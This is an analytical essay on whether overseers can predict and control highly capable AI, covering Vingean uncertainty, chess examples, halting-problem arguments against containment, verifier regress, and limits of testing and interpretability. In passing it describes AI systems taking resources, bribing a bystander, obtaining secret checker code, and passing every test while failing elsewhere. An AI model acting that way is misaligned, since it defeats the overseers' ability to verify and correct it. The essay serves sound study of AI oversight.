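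Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't show that a simple overseer will be good enough. The function h in the theorem, which maps the system's state S to the overseer's response, can be arbitrarily hard to compute. Suppose S is the product of two very large primes, and the right response depends on whether the smaller one ends in a 3. The answer is a single bit, but nobody knows a fast way to find it with an ordinary computer. Checking a large program for security holes can be hard in the same way.

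Even an exact model may not allow long-range prediction. In *Requisite Complexity*, a modern reassessment of the 1970 paper, Crutchfield counts the inherent difficulty of prediction and design among the main lessons of twentieth-century mathematics and physics, and gives chaos as an example. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles every second and drops any whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. The rule is simple, but each doubling also doubles any error in the measurement. Someone who knows the starting number to 20 binary digits knows nothing about where it will be after 20 seconds. A regulator that could measure the number every second and push it back towards its target would not need to predict that far ahead.

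## Predicting the outcome without predicting the method

A regulator that keeps pushing a chaotic number back towards a target also makes the number easy to predict. Anyone who knows the target and trusts the regulator can say roughly where the number will be in an hour, without knowing any of the pushes in advance.

This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty when the regulator is more capable than the person predicting it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes it as becoming less sure of an agent's exact actions but more sure of their final result. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind far beyond the human level. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story.

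### The drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction the friend may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and Yudkowsky can't predict which. With 20 junctions, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. He is still confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

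Most predictions work differently. To predict where the planets will be, astronomers start with their present positions and calculate forwards step by step. Sometimes a shortcut makes those steps unnecessary. If a coin shows heads and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, because 100 is even. But that shortcut also gives the coin's face at every minute in between, whereas the airport prediction gives only the end of the journey. The airport prediction requires knowing that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city, but not where the journey starts.

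One reader replied that this isn't strange, because all control systems behave this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This seems right, and it explains why the prediction works. The friend chooses each turn because it leads to the airport, so if a road is closed, the friend will take a different route there.

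Another reader objected that a pinball's path is also hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. A third replied that the two cases differ. If we knew the odds for every bounce, we could work out where the ball would end up, but knowing the odds for each of a skilled agent's steps isn't enough to predict the outcome, as chess shows.

### Forty moves and one result

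The Elo system rates chess players by their results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Suppose a spectator is watching a player with an 800-point advantage and can guess each of her moves with probability one half. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is (½)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But the spectator can predict that she will win and will nearly always be right. If we ignore draws, the result has an entropy of 0.081 bits, while the 40 moves have an entropy of at least 40 bits.

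This confidence comes from the gap in skill between the players. Against an equal opponent, her moves would be just as hard to guess, and so would the result. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky's belief that Kasparov is better raises the probability he gives to final positions that are wins for Kasparov. It doesn't change his guesses about moves, because he would guess the same move for either player in any given position.

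The prediction also has to be coarse. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions, and predicting the exact one would be nearly as hard as predicting the moves.

In some tasks, no margin of competence is possible. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes problems in which every attempt short of the solution looks equally bad. For example, a brilliant burglar who has only the dial of a safe with a random combination must try combinations one by one, like anyone else. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that in chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it affects visible motion, so even an arbitrarily intelligent agent can't know some important things about the future. If the agent's success depends on one of those things, we can't be confident that it will succeed.

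### The same guesses about a worse player

Deep Blue was the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. In a thought experiment from Arbital, you give odds for each move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your odds. On every turn, you have the same expectations about the two players' next moves, but you expect Deep Blue to play much better.

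Suppose that on each of 40 turns, two moves look equally good to you, but one is a blunder that loses the game. You give each move a probability of one half. Deep Blue avoids the blunder every time. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin, so it avoids all 40 blunders only about once in a trillion games. Your probabilities for each turn were reasonable given what you could see, but they left out your knowledge that Deep Blue would keep choosing correctly.

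*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses chess to explain how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the method. The rules of chess determine what follows from every move, but nobody can work out all the consequences. A stronger player knows more of them than you do, so you can predict the result better than your guesses about individual moves would allow.

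A move you thought unlikely should make you expect to do worse against Deep Blue, which has probably found something you missed, but better against RandomBlue, which has probably picked a bad move by chance. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that a completely random player's moves are also hard to predict, although we can predict that the player will lose. So unpredictable moves with a predictable result show skill only if the result is the one the player was trying to reach.

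### An agent whose goal is unknown

Suppose the player with the 800-point advantage might be a hustler who wants to lose this game to raise the stakes for the next one. She can lose whenever she likes. If you think there is a 50 per cent chance that she wants to win, her expected score is 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.495. Even if she always won when she tried to, it would be only 0.5. Her skill makes the result depend on her goal, so you need to know her goal to predict the result.

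*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* states the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If this is true, we can infer very little about what an AI system will try to bring about from how capable it is. *If Anyone Builds It* says only that smarter AIs will more predictably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward", which helps an overseer who knows the destination.

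We can still make some predictions about an agent with an unknown goal. Arbital suggests that if we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in its technical research agenda that more resources help with nearly all goals, so by default a superintelligent agent would have an incentive to take resources that people are using. This prediction gives an overseer reason to think the outcome may fall outside the target set, when the overseer hopes to establish that it will fall inside.

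We might also infer the goal from the agent's past behavior. If a driver's last ten trips all ended at the airport, the next one probably will too. This inference can be wrong, as it was for the robot whose success in the labyrinth was also consistent with a preference for red ground.

### A known goal and its side effects

Even if we know the agent's goal and correctly predict that it will achieve it, we can't infer from this what else will happen. The friend might reach the airport as predicted, but drive at twice the speed limit and knock the mirror off a parked van on the way.

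Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, says that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. The risk depends more on how the agent chooses among the paths than on how many are unsafe. Suppose 1,000 routes lead to the airport, ten of them are dangerous, and a driver takes the fastest. If danger has nothing to do with speed, the chance that the driver takes a dangerous route is 1 per cent. If the ten dangerous routes are also the ten fastest, the driver will take one of them. A less competent driver might not find any of those ten, so greater competence can make a side effect more likely.

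This problem goes away if the friend also cares about everyone else on the road, because their safety is then part of the goal. But if the goal leaves out anything else that matters to us, we need a separate reason to expect that thing to turn out well.

Chess examples understate the difficulty of predicting what a general AI system will do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that a top chess program makes moves no human could predict but generally does nothing except play chess. Training can give a general system abilities that nobody expected, so people may not foresee even what kinds of thing it will do.

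Yudkowsky (2015) makes a similar distinction in *Cognitive uncontainability*. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. That prediction is safe only if the program can do nothing except make chess moves. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Although tic-tac-toe is simple enough for a person to play perfectly, the world around the computer is too complex for a person to foresee everything the program might do.

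### Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He offers a short proof by contradiction that a superintelligence is unpredictable in this sense:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
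2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The contradiction arises only if the person predicts every decision, so the proof does not rule out predicting nearly all of them. Someone could foresee 39 of a chess program's 40 moves and still be a worse player, because they would have made a losing blunder in place of the other one.

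Someone can predict a system perfectly without being as smart as it is. A person with a second copy of a chess program can run it from the same state, with the same settings and random numbers, and learn each move in advance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* excludes this case with the words "without machine aid". The principle is otherwise close to Yampolskiy's conclusion, but it applies only where the task is too complicated for perfect play. A reader objected that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's calculations with pen and paper, though it would take far too long. So the third step of the proof depends on whether "smart" takes account of speed and tools.

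The proof also doesn't cover decisions we can predict because we know the right answer. If a superintelligence's goal is to sort the list 3, 1, 2, it will produce 1, 2, 3.

Yampolskiy says that unpredictability doesn't prevent statistical predictions that are better than random, though it limits how good they can be. He accepts that we might learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty" even if we can't predict every step towards it. He notes that Deep Blue's developers didn't know its moves in advance but did know that it would try to win. He also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable at a coarser level even though there is no shortcut for predicting their details.

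Other predictions come from what we know about the world rather than about the agent. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. We can make such predictions only where we know the rules. As Yudkowsky points out, someone from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't recognize it as a way to cool a house.

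Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This seems doubtful, because a random number generator has no intelligence and yet is as surprising as anything can be. A system that is less competent than we are overall may also surprise us by looking for solutions where people seldom look.

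Yampolskiy argues that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, partly because it is unpredictable. But the proof concerns exact decisions, while safety depends on outcomes. As with the sorting programs, an outcome can be certain even when the method is not. Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligence acting in the open world is nothing like a sorting program. That is true, but then the danger comes from unknown goals and side effects, which the proof doesn't cover.

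### Whether we can know the goal

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term *prediction problem* for the problem of finding a method that predicts whether a system's outcomes will fall in the target set. They agree that nobody has to predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to know that the move will bring it closer to winning. But they think it is a mistake to conclude that knowing an AI system's goal solves the problem. In their view, the goal is the very thing we can't take for granted, whichever of three accounts of goals we accept:

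- A goal may be a summary of what a system does. On this account, rabbits want carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. To know that a system doesn't want to hurt people, we would already have to know that it tends not to.
- A goal may be something the system learns in training, as the robot in the labyrinth did. To find out what it has learned, we again seem to need to predict what it will do.
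- Engineers may build the goal in directly. If we knew such a goal, it would solve the prediction problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a "technological fantasy" for the kinds of system most likely to become generally intelligent.

The airport example assumes that we already know a lot about the friend. We know what the friend wants because they have told us, we have known them for years, and we have a lifetime's experience of other people. We have much less evidence of this kind about a newly trained AI system.

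But their charge that the first account is circular seems too strong. Kasparov's record only summarises his past results, but people who bet on him because of it would have won a lot of money. Reasoning from past behaviour to future behaviour isn't circular, though it can go wrong when conditions change. The main difficulty is deciding how well a system's behaviour in training predicts what it will do afterwards. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no reason to believe that what a system learns from human feedback will carry over correctly once people start using it, and they consider such training "essentially worthless" as an answer to the prediction problem.

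### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the prediction problem may have no solution. The halting problem, a limit on what programs can determine about other programs, rules out only a prediction method that works for every system, but they want to show that even a method designed for one highly intelligent system is impossible.

Their argument is about deliberation, by which they mean making up one's mind about what to do or believe. A "safety-prediction algorithm" is a method for predicting whether a system will stay in the target set. The argument runs as follows:

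1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm exists for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that changes how likely it is to leave the target set.
3. Therefore no such algorithm exists.

They support the second premise with three further claims:

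- **2.1** Anyone who has a prediction algorithm for an AI system can use it to work out how those deliberations will end.
- **2.2** If an agent is intelligent enough, it can run any computation that is simple enough compared with its own workings.
- **2.3** The algorithm must be less complex than the system whose safety it predicts.

If we could predict a system's decision with a simple method, the system could use the same method and skip the thinking.

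The first premise is compatible with thinking following physical laws. In their example, someone with a detailed enough scan of your brain might be able to predict whether you will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. The scan wouldn't help you, because working out your choice from your brain states would take far more computation than just choosing. They offer no proof of this premise but say they find it intuitively plausible. They think it isn't limited to human minds, because any intelligent agent has to weigh the reasons for and against an action before it can know whether they favor it overall.

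A contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) gives a different argument for a similar conclusion. If you could predict your own actions, you could do something else, and the prediction would be wrong. This argument applies only if the agent knows the prediction and can defy it. A contrary driver who learns that you expect a left turn can turn right. But if all the roads lead to the airport, the driver can't defy the prediction that the car will end up there.

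### How much depends on "with certainty"

The obvious objection is that safety may not require certainty, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this blocks the argument. If a safety-prediction algorithm gives only a high probability, the first premise would have to be that no intelligent system can predict its own decisions with high probability, which is false. For example, without thinking about it in detail, one of them can predict fairly confidently that he won't have ice cream for dinner. They conclude that the argument counts against provably safe AI but doesn't apply to methods that give probabilities.

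They still doubt that probabilities will be enough. When the stakes are very high, they want proof that the prediction's error stays within a known margin, and they know of no method that provides this for generally intelligent systems. The size of the margin matters because small risks add up over many decisions. If a system makes a million independent decisions and each has a one in a million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. That would be intolerable if the failure were human extinction, but might be acceptable if it were a misspelt address.

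The other reason is the good regulator theorem. They take it to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls, so it would be just as complex and need predicting just as much. The theorem doesn't show this, as the closed shutter example makes clear.

The argument has a further problem that they don't discuss. The first premise is about the exact result of a deliberation, but a safety-prediction algorithm only has to determine whether the result falls in the target set. For example, a chess program that considers only legal moves can predict with certainty, before it starts deliberating, that its next move will be legal, even though it can't yet predict which move it will choose. It can make this prediction without cutting its deliberation short.

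Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that the program's deliberation never changes the chance of an illegal move, and that their argument covers only deliberations that do change the chance of leaving the target set. But then the argument doesn't apply to systems whose harmful options someone has removed. If an AI agent has no means of deleting a company's files, both the agent and its overseer can know that it won't delete them, whatever it decides. Claim 2.1 doesn't hold in such cases, because the agent's safety doesn't depend on its deliberation. The argument is stronger where the agent needs the dangerous option for its work and we have to rely on it to choose well.

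### How much depends on "simpler than the system"

A predictor can work even if it is as complex as the system it predicts. For example, a copy of the system, given the same inputs and run on a faster computer, could reach each decision before the original does. This is a counterexample to Claim 2.3, according to which a safety-prediction algorithm has to be simpler than the system.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for predictors that need more computation than the system they predict, but add that such a predictor must not be generally intelligent. Otherwise it would need a predictor of its own, and so on forever. This rules out using a copy of the system as the predictor. They regard the existence of a predictor that is complex enough but not generally intelligent as pure speculation.

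Chess has something like this in the endgame tablebase, a table that gives the result, with perfect play, of every position with at most seven pieces. It takes up far more storage than a chess program, but looking up a position requires no search, and the table is never wrong about whether a position is won. This shows that the idea isn't absurd, but it doesn't show that anyone could build such a predictor for a general AI system, because the number of positions grows enormously with each extra piece and the world has no fixed list of positions.

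They also consider avoiding claim 2.2 by building a system that can't use the algorithm that predicts its safety, either because it can't run the algorithm or because it doesn't know its own code. They call this ad hoc and say nobody has any idea how to build an agent that can learn flexibly but can't learn or do some relatively simple thing. Such an inability may not be necessary. An overseer could run the algorithm on a separate computer and keep the system's code secret, which would prevent the system from using them for as long as the secret held. A highly capable system might still obtain both the algorithm and its own code.

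A simpler approach is for an overseer to let the system finish deliberating, look at the action it proposes and then decide whether to allow it. This doesn't require prediction as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, which is knowing the result before the deliberation starts. The system could use the same check, but only after deliberating, so the check wouldn't save it any thinking. The overseer still has to predict what the action will do, which is not always easy.

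## Impossibility arguments from computability and from finite evidence

An overseer who checks an AI system's proposal to run a program has to work out what the program will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program, even whether it will ever stop. Some writers infer that nobody can verify or control a highly capable AI system. Others reach a similar conclusion because any record of a system's behaviour is finite. Neither argument uses Ashby's law.

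### The halting problem

Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, there is no such number. Anyone who could tell whether this program stops would know whether the conjecture is true. Running the program would settle the question only if it stopped.

The *halting problem* is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input and always correctly determines whether the program stops. Suppose somebody has written such an algorithm, called Checker. We can then write another program, called Contrary, that takes the text of a program and does the following:

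1. It runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If Checker's answer is yes, Contrary runs forever.
3. If Checker's answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if Checker answers that it stops, and stops if Checker answers that it runs forever. Checker is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

The halting problem is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligent machines are physical devices, and that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine, the idealised computer with unlimited memory that Turing used in his proof. This is a thesis about physics, not a theorem, but if it is true, even a superintelligent overseer couldn't solve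 the halting problem.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to *semantic* properties, which depend only on what output a program gives for each input. Sorting lists correctly is a semantic property, but being under 100 lines long is not. Rice proved that a semantic property is undecidable whenever some programs have it and others don't.

Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then sorts the list it is given. If T stops, the new program sorts correctly. If T never stops, the new program never starts sorting. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

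Infinitely many programs sort lists, and they all give the same results, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it is one of them. An overseer can still check each list a program returns.

The restriction to semantic properties matters because some non-semantic properties are decidable. One example is whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input, which anyone can find out by running it for 1,000 steps.

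### A program that does harm if another program stops

The best-known application of these results to AI is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They suppose that an overseer has an algorithm called Harm, which takes any program and its input and always correctly determines whether running the program would harm people. They then describe a program called HaltHarm:

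1. Run program T on input I, isolated from the outside world.
2. If T stops, do something that harms people.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops. If Harm existed, it would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so Harm cannot exist. For example, if T searched for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, Harm would have to settle the conjecture.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no algorithm can always stop such a machine when it would do harm and let it act when it would not.

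Their discussion is more cautious than their title. They accept that people handle other undecidable problems with approximate methods, and say that an overseer would at best have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. They point out that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence.

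Harm must never make a mistake in either direction, which is more than safety requires. Suppose an overseer allows a program only if it finds a proof, within an hour, that the program is harmless. If the proofs are sound, this overseer never allows a harmful program, and it can block HaltHarm without settling Goldbach's conjecture. But it also blocks harmless programs when it finds no proof. Turing's result implies that it will always block some harmless programs, but not how many or whether anyone needs them. It could block a great many harmless AI systems that act in the open world, because nobody knows how to define harm precisely, let alone prove that a system will avoid it.

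Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle called the *busy beaver* to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyse. The aim is to find which Turing machine with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can do this for every number of states. For five states, the record-holder since 1989 writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether it was the winner, because about 40 other machines had not been proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was. The five-state case took 35 years to settle, and its machines are far simpler than any AI system, but people did settle it even though no algorithm solves the general problem.

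### All programs or one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, distinguishes the general problem from particular cases. No algorithm can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, we can easily predict the behavior of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. If undecidability made every individual program unpredictable, nobody could rely on a pocket calculator.

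This reply is not enough, because predicting a single program can be as hard as predicting all programs if its input can contain another program. For example, a Python interpreter is a single program that runs whatever Python code someone gives it. No algorithm can tell, for every piece of code, whether the interpreter will finish. This is why Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program.

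CSER answers that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that it wouldn't need to, because the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they do. The system's effective variety may therefore be much smaller than its intrinsic variety.

This seems logically right, but the restriction could make many AI agents less useful. They are useful precisely because they write and run new code, and engineers would have to limit which code they can run or for how long. CSER also accepts that a program's consequences may be very hard to foresee in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting them, and regards this as a great potential source of risk.

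Fox objects to a different part of the argument, the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine is superintelligent. They state the theorem without its restriction to semantic properties. Fox concludes that the theorem can't in general settle whether traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral are decidable. Fox's objection doesn't show that any of them is decidable.

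### Systems built from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, call an AI system aligned if a given judging program would approve of all its outputs. They accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of parts already proved to be aligned, combined only in ways that preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many systems, each guaranteed to be aligned, so an unbounded variety of internal methods doesn't rule out a guarantee.

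The difficulty is combining parts in a way that preserves the property. A program that reads private files and a program that sends email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the files.

Halting is easier to preserve. Each layer of a simple neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. If its input also has a fixed length, an overseer could in principle try every input. But even a colour picture 32 pixels square takes 24,576 bits, so the number of possible pictures has 7,399 digits.

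Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judging program on each output and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless one. This works for any system that always finishes, provided the judging program is reliable. They say writing a reliable one is the main difficulty.

AI agents make this harder because they run a model repeatedly in a loop that might never end, so the judge might never receive a final output to examine. One solution is to stop the agent after a fixed number of steps. Another suggestion is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward that grows with time until it exceeds any possible gain. But the penalty is guaranteed to stop the agent only if the agent tries to maximize that reward, and whether it does is part of what an overseer needs to find out.

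They also claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true only in special cases, such as when the set of possible inputs is finite. Suppose a program takes a whole number n, runs another program T for n steps, and outputs 1 if T has stopped and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but finding out whether it ever outputs 1 means finding out whether T ever stops. The overseer therefore needs a finite set of possible inputs as well as a guarantee of halting.

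The halting problem is decidable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. If a computer receives no new input and runs for more steps than it has possible states, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. But a computer with only a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with 301,030 digits, so nobody could work through them all.

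### Computational irreducibility

A process is *computationally irreducible* if there is no shortcut to finding out what it will do: "You have to watch it run" (ScienceBlog, *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible*). The coin that someone turns over every minute has a shortcut, so it is not irreducible.

A likely example of an irreducible process uses a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. The process squares a starting number, keeps the remainder after dividing by N, and then does the same to that remainder, for a million steps in all. Someone who knows only N can find the result by doing every step, and no much faster method is known. But someone who knows the two primes can find it with a short calculation, so a process can be irreducible for one observer and not for another.

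Irreducibility is different from undecidability. We can always find out what an irreducible process will do in its next million steps by running it for a million steps, and a faster computer gives the answer sooner. No computer, however fast, can solve the halting problem for every program. But irreducibility can affect machines with finite memory, where the halting problem is decidable in principle.

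An overseer can therefore use a faster copy to predict an irreducible AI system. But the copy needs the same inputs as the original, and if those include conversations with people, the overseer would have to predict what the people will say. For some purposes a coarser prediction is enough, such as that a sorting program will output a list in order.

### From undecidability to managed misalignment

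Hector Zenil's research group uses both ideas in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2026). They claim to prove, using the halting problem, that nobody can fully control AI agents and that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general systems. They propose accepting this and using many AI agents with different goals, so that the agents keep each other in check.

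An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), also argues informally from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms an algorithm can list, leaves some true statements unproved. The paper argues that a general AI system will come across such statements and have to use rules of thumb or outside data to decide what to do, so it may act unpredictably. But Gödel's theorem doesn't show that the facts we need for safety are among the unprovable ones. An agent can be unable to prove some facts about numbers and still reliably leave other people's files alone.

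Undecidability also does not make misalignment inevitable. Even if no algorithm can tell safe systems from unsafe ones in every case, a particular system may still be safe, and someone may be able to prove it.

The argument for using many agents, as for using several independent safeguards, is that they are unlikely to all fail at once. But if five agents each have an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will, so the proposal depends on the other agents being able to stop it. The agents may also not be independent, since the 2025 version itself suggests that the models it tested may share biases from their training data.

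Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates with two sets of language models and analysed 1,029 comments. In the first set, a human expert tried to provoke proprietary models such as ChatGPT. The second set contained open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to provoke the rest. The proprietary models mostly kept to their views. The open models changed theirs more often, and their comments formed over 12 clusters of meaning, compared with at most five for the proprietary models. The researchers conclude that the open models' diversity makes them more resilient as a group.

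The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open models, because one group faced a single human provocateur and the other faced two AI provocateurs. The measures of influence are also loose. In the 2025 version, a drop in an agent's stability score is attributed to a provocateur if the agent's comment is close enough in time and meaning to one of the provocateur's. In a 50-comment debate, a comment straight after a provocateur's needs a similarity of only about 0.4 out of 1 to meet this test. Two comments on the same topic might well be that similar even if neither influenced the other. More comments also come straight after a provocateur's when there are two provocateurs.

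It is also unclear why changing one's views more often should count as resilience. In the 2025 version, two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with provocateurs assigned to question human-centred values and propose extreme solutions. Easily persuaded agents might help people steer a group away from harm, or help a malicious agent do the opposite. The debates did not test whether the agents could stop another agent from acting. According to ScienceBlog, nobody has tested the idea on AI systems that run infrastructure or make medical decisions.

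### Who checks the checker

A certificate of safety may also become invalid when a system changes itself. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers a system that follows a fixed rule to turn each version of itself into the next, and asks whether any algorithm can tell in advance if the next version will be safe when an overseer knows that the present one is.

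The preprint applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status after the change. No algorithm can decide which programs have this property if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

One of the preprint's examples shows that this doesn't follow. There, "safe" means giving an answer for every input, and the rule turns every program into one that answers at most one input. The next version is therefore never safe, and an overseer can know this without calculating anything. The overseer can't always decide whether the present version is safe, but the conclusion assumes that the overseer already knows that.

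The conclusion does hold for some other rules. For example, the program that outputs 1 once T has stopped always gives an answer. If its next version will freeze on the first number for which the present version outputs 1, and on every number after that, then the next version is safe only if T never stops. It may be impossible to determine whether T ever stops.

There are also rules under which safety always lasts. Suppose every version of a system must send its messages through the same filter, which no version can change and which lets nothing leave the building. The system can keep learning without ever sending a message outside. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting how a system may change itself can avoid the theorem, though it also reduces how much the system can improve.

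Gumbau Mezquita then considers a chain of AI systems, each checking the one before it, and argues that a supervisor able to verify everything a general AI system does must be just as general, and so just as hard to certify. However long the chain is, its last supervisor remains uncertified. Following Yampolskiy, Gumbau Mezquita calls this the *verifier regress* and uses it to argue against schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

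The regress depends on the assumption that every supervisor is a general system that keeps modifying itself. A program that checks mathematical proofs can be short and never change, so engineers can examine it once and keep using it. It can check a proof that it could never have found, just as someone can check that a list is sorted without knowing how to sort. A chain of supervisors could end with such a program, though only for systems that can supply proofs of their safety. The preprint discusses this kind of arrangement elsewhere and notes a drawback: the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complicated for the checker.

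Gumbau Mezquita also replies to Melo and colleagues in a preprint, accepting that an algorithm can decide whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, though it might take far too long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in every finite system of every size. This matters if a system can add memory without limit. If its owner sets a maximum size, there are only finitely many possible systems, though far too many to check one by one.

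### A perfect record fits too many systems

An overseer who can't prove that a system is safe can still test it, but for any finite list of tests, Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that passes all of them and fails everywhere else. If the overseer adds a new test every day, the system can change every day so that it passes the tests so far but would fail the next one. Such a system is unlikely to arise by accident, but passing every test doesn't rule it out.

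This result applies to overseers who judge a system only by how it behaves in tests. Someone who reads a short program that doubles any whole number can prove that its output is always even, without running it at all. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that looking inside an AI system doesn't give us this kind of knowledge. His 2024 paper *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands* is about large language models, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

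1. These models are so complex that researchers have to infer what a model has learned from observations of its outputs and its internal activity.
2. For every aligned function that fits those observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well and deviate only later, or under conditions that haven't yet occurred.
3. The observations therefore can't show which function the model has learned.

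Arvan draws on an example by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit both the ordinary rule for addition and a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the same answers when both numbers are below 57 but gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in their past answers shows which rule they were following. Similarly, if an AI system has behaved well in every situation so far, nothing in that record shows which rule it is following.

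Arvan concludes that the best anyone can hope for is to control misaligned models.

### The problem of induction

The obvious reply is that this is the general problem of induction and isn't specific to AI. For any bridge that has stood for 100 years, we can describe infinitely many ways it could collapse tomorrow that are consistent with its record, yet people still cross bridges. The argument also counts against Arvan's own recommendation, because a lock or any other control that has held so far might fail tomorrow.

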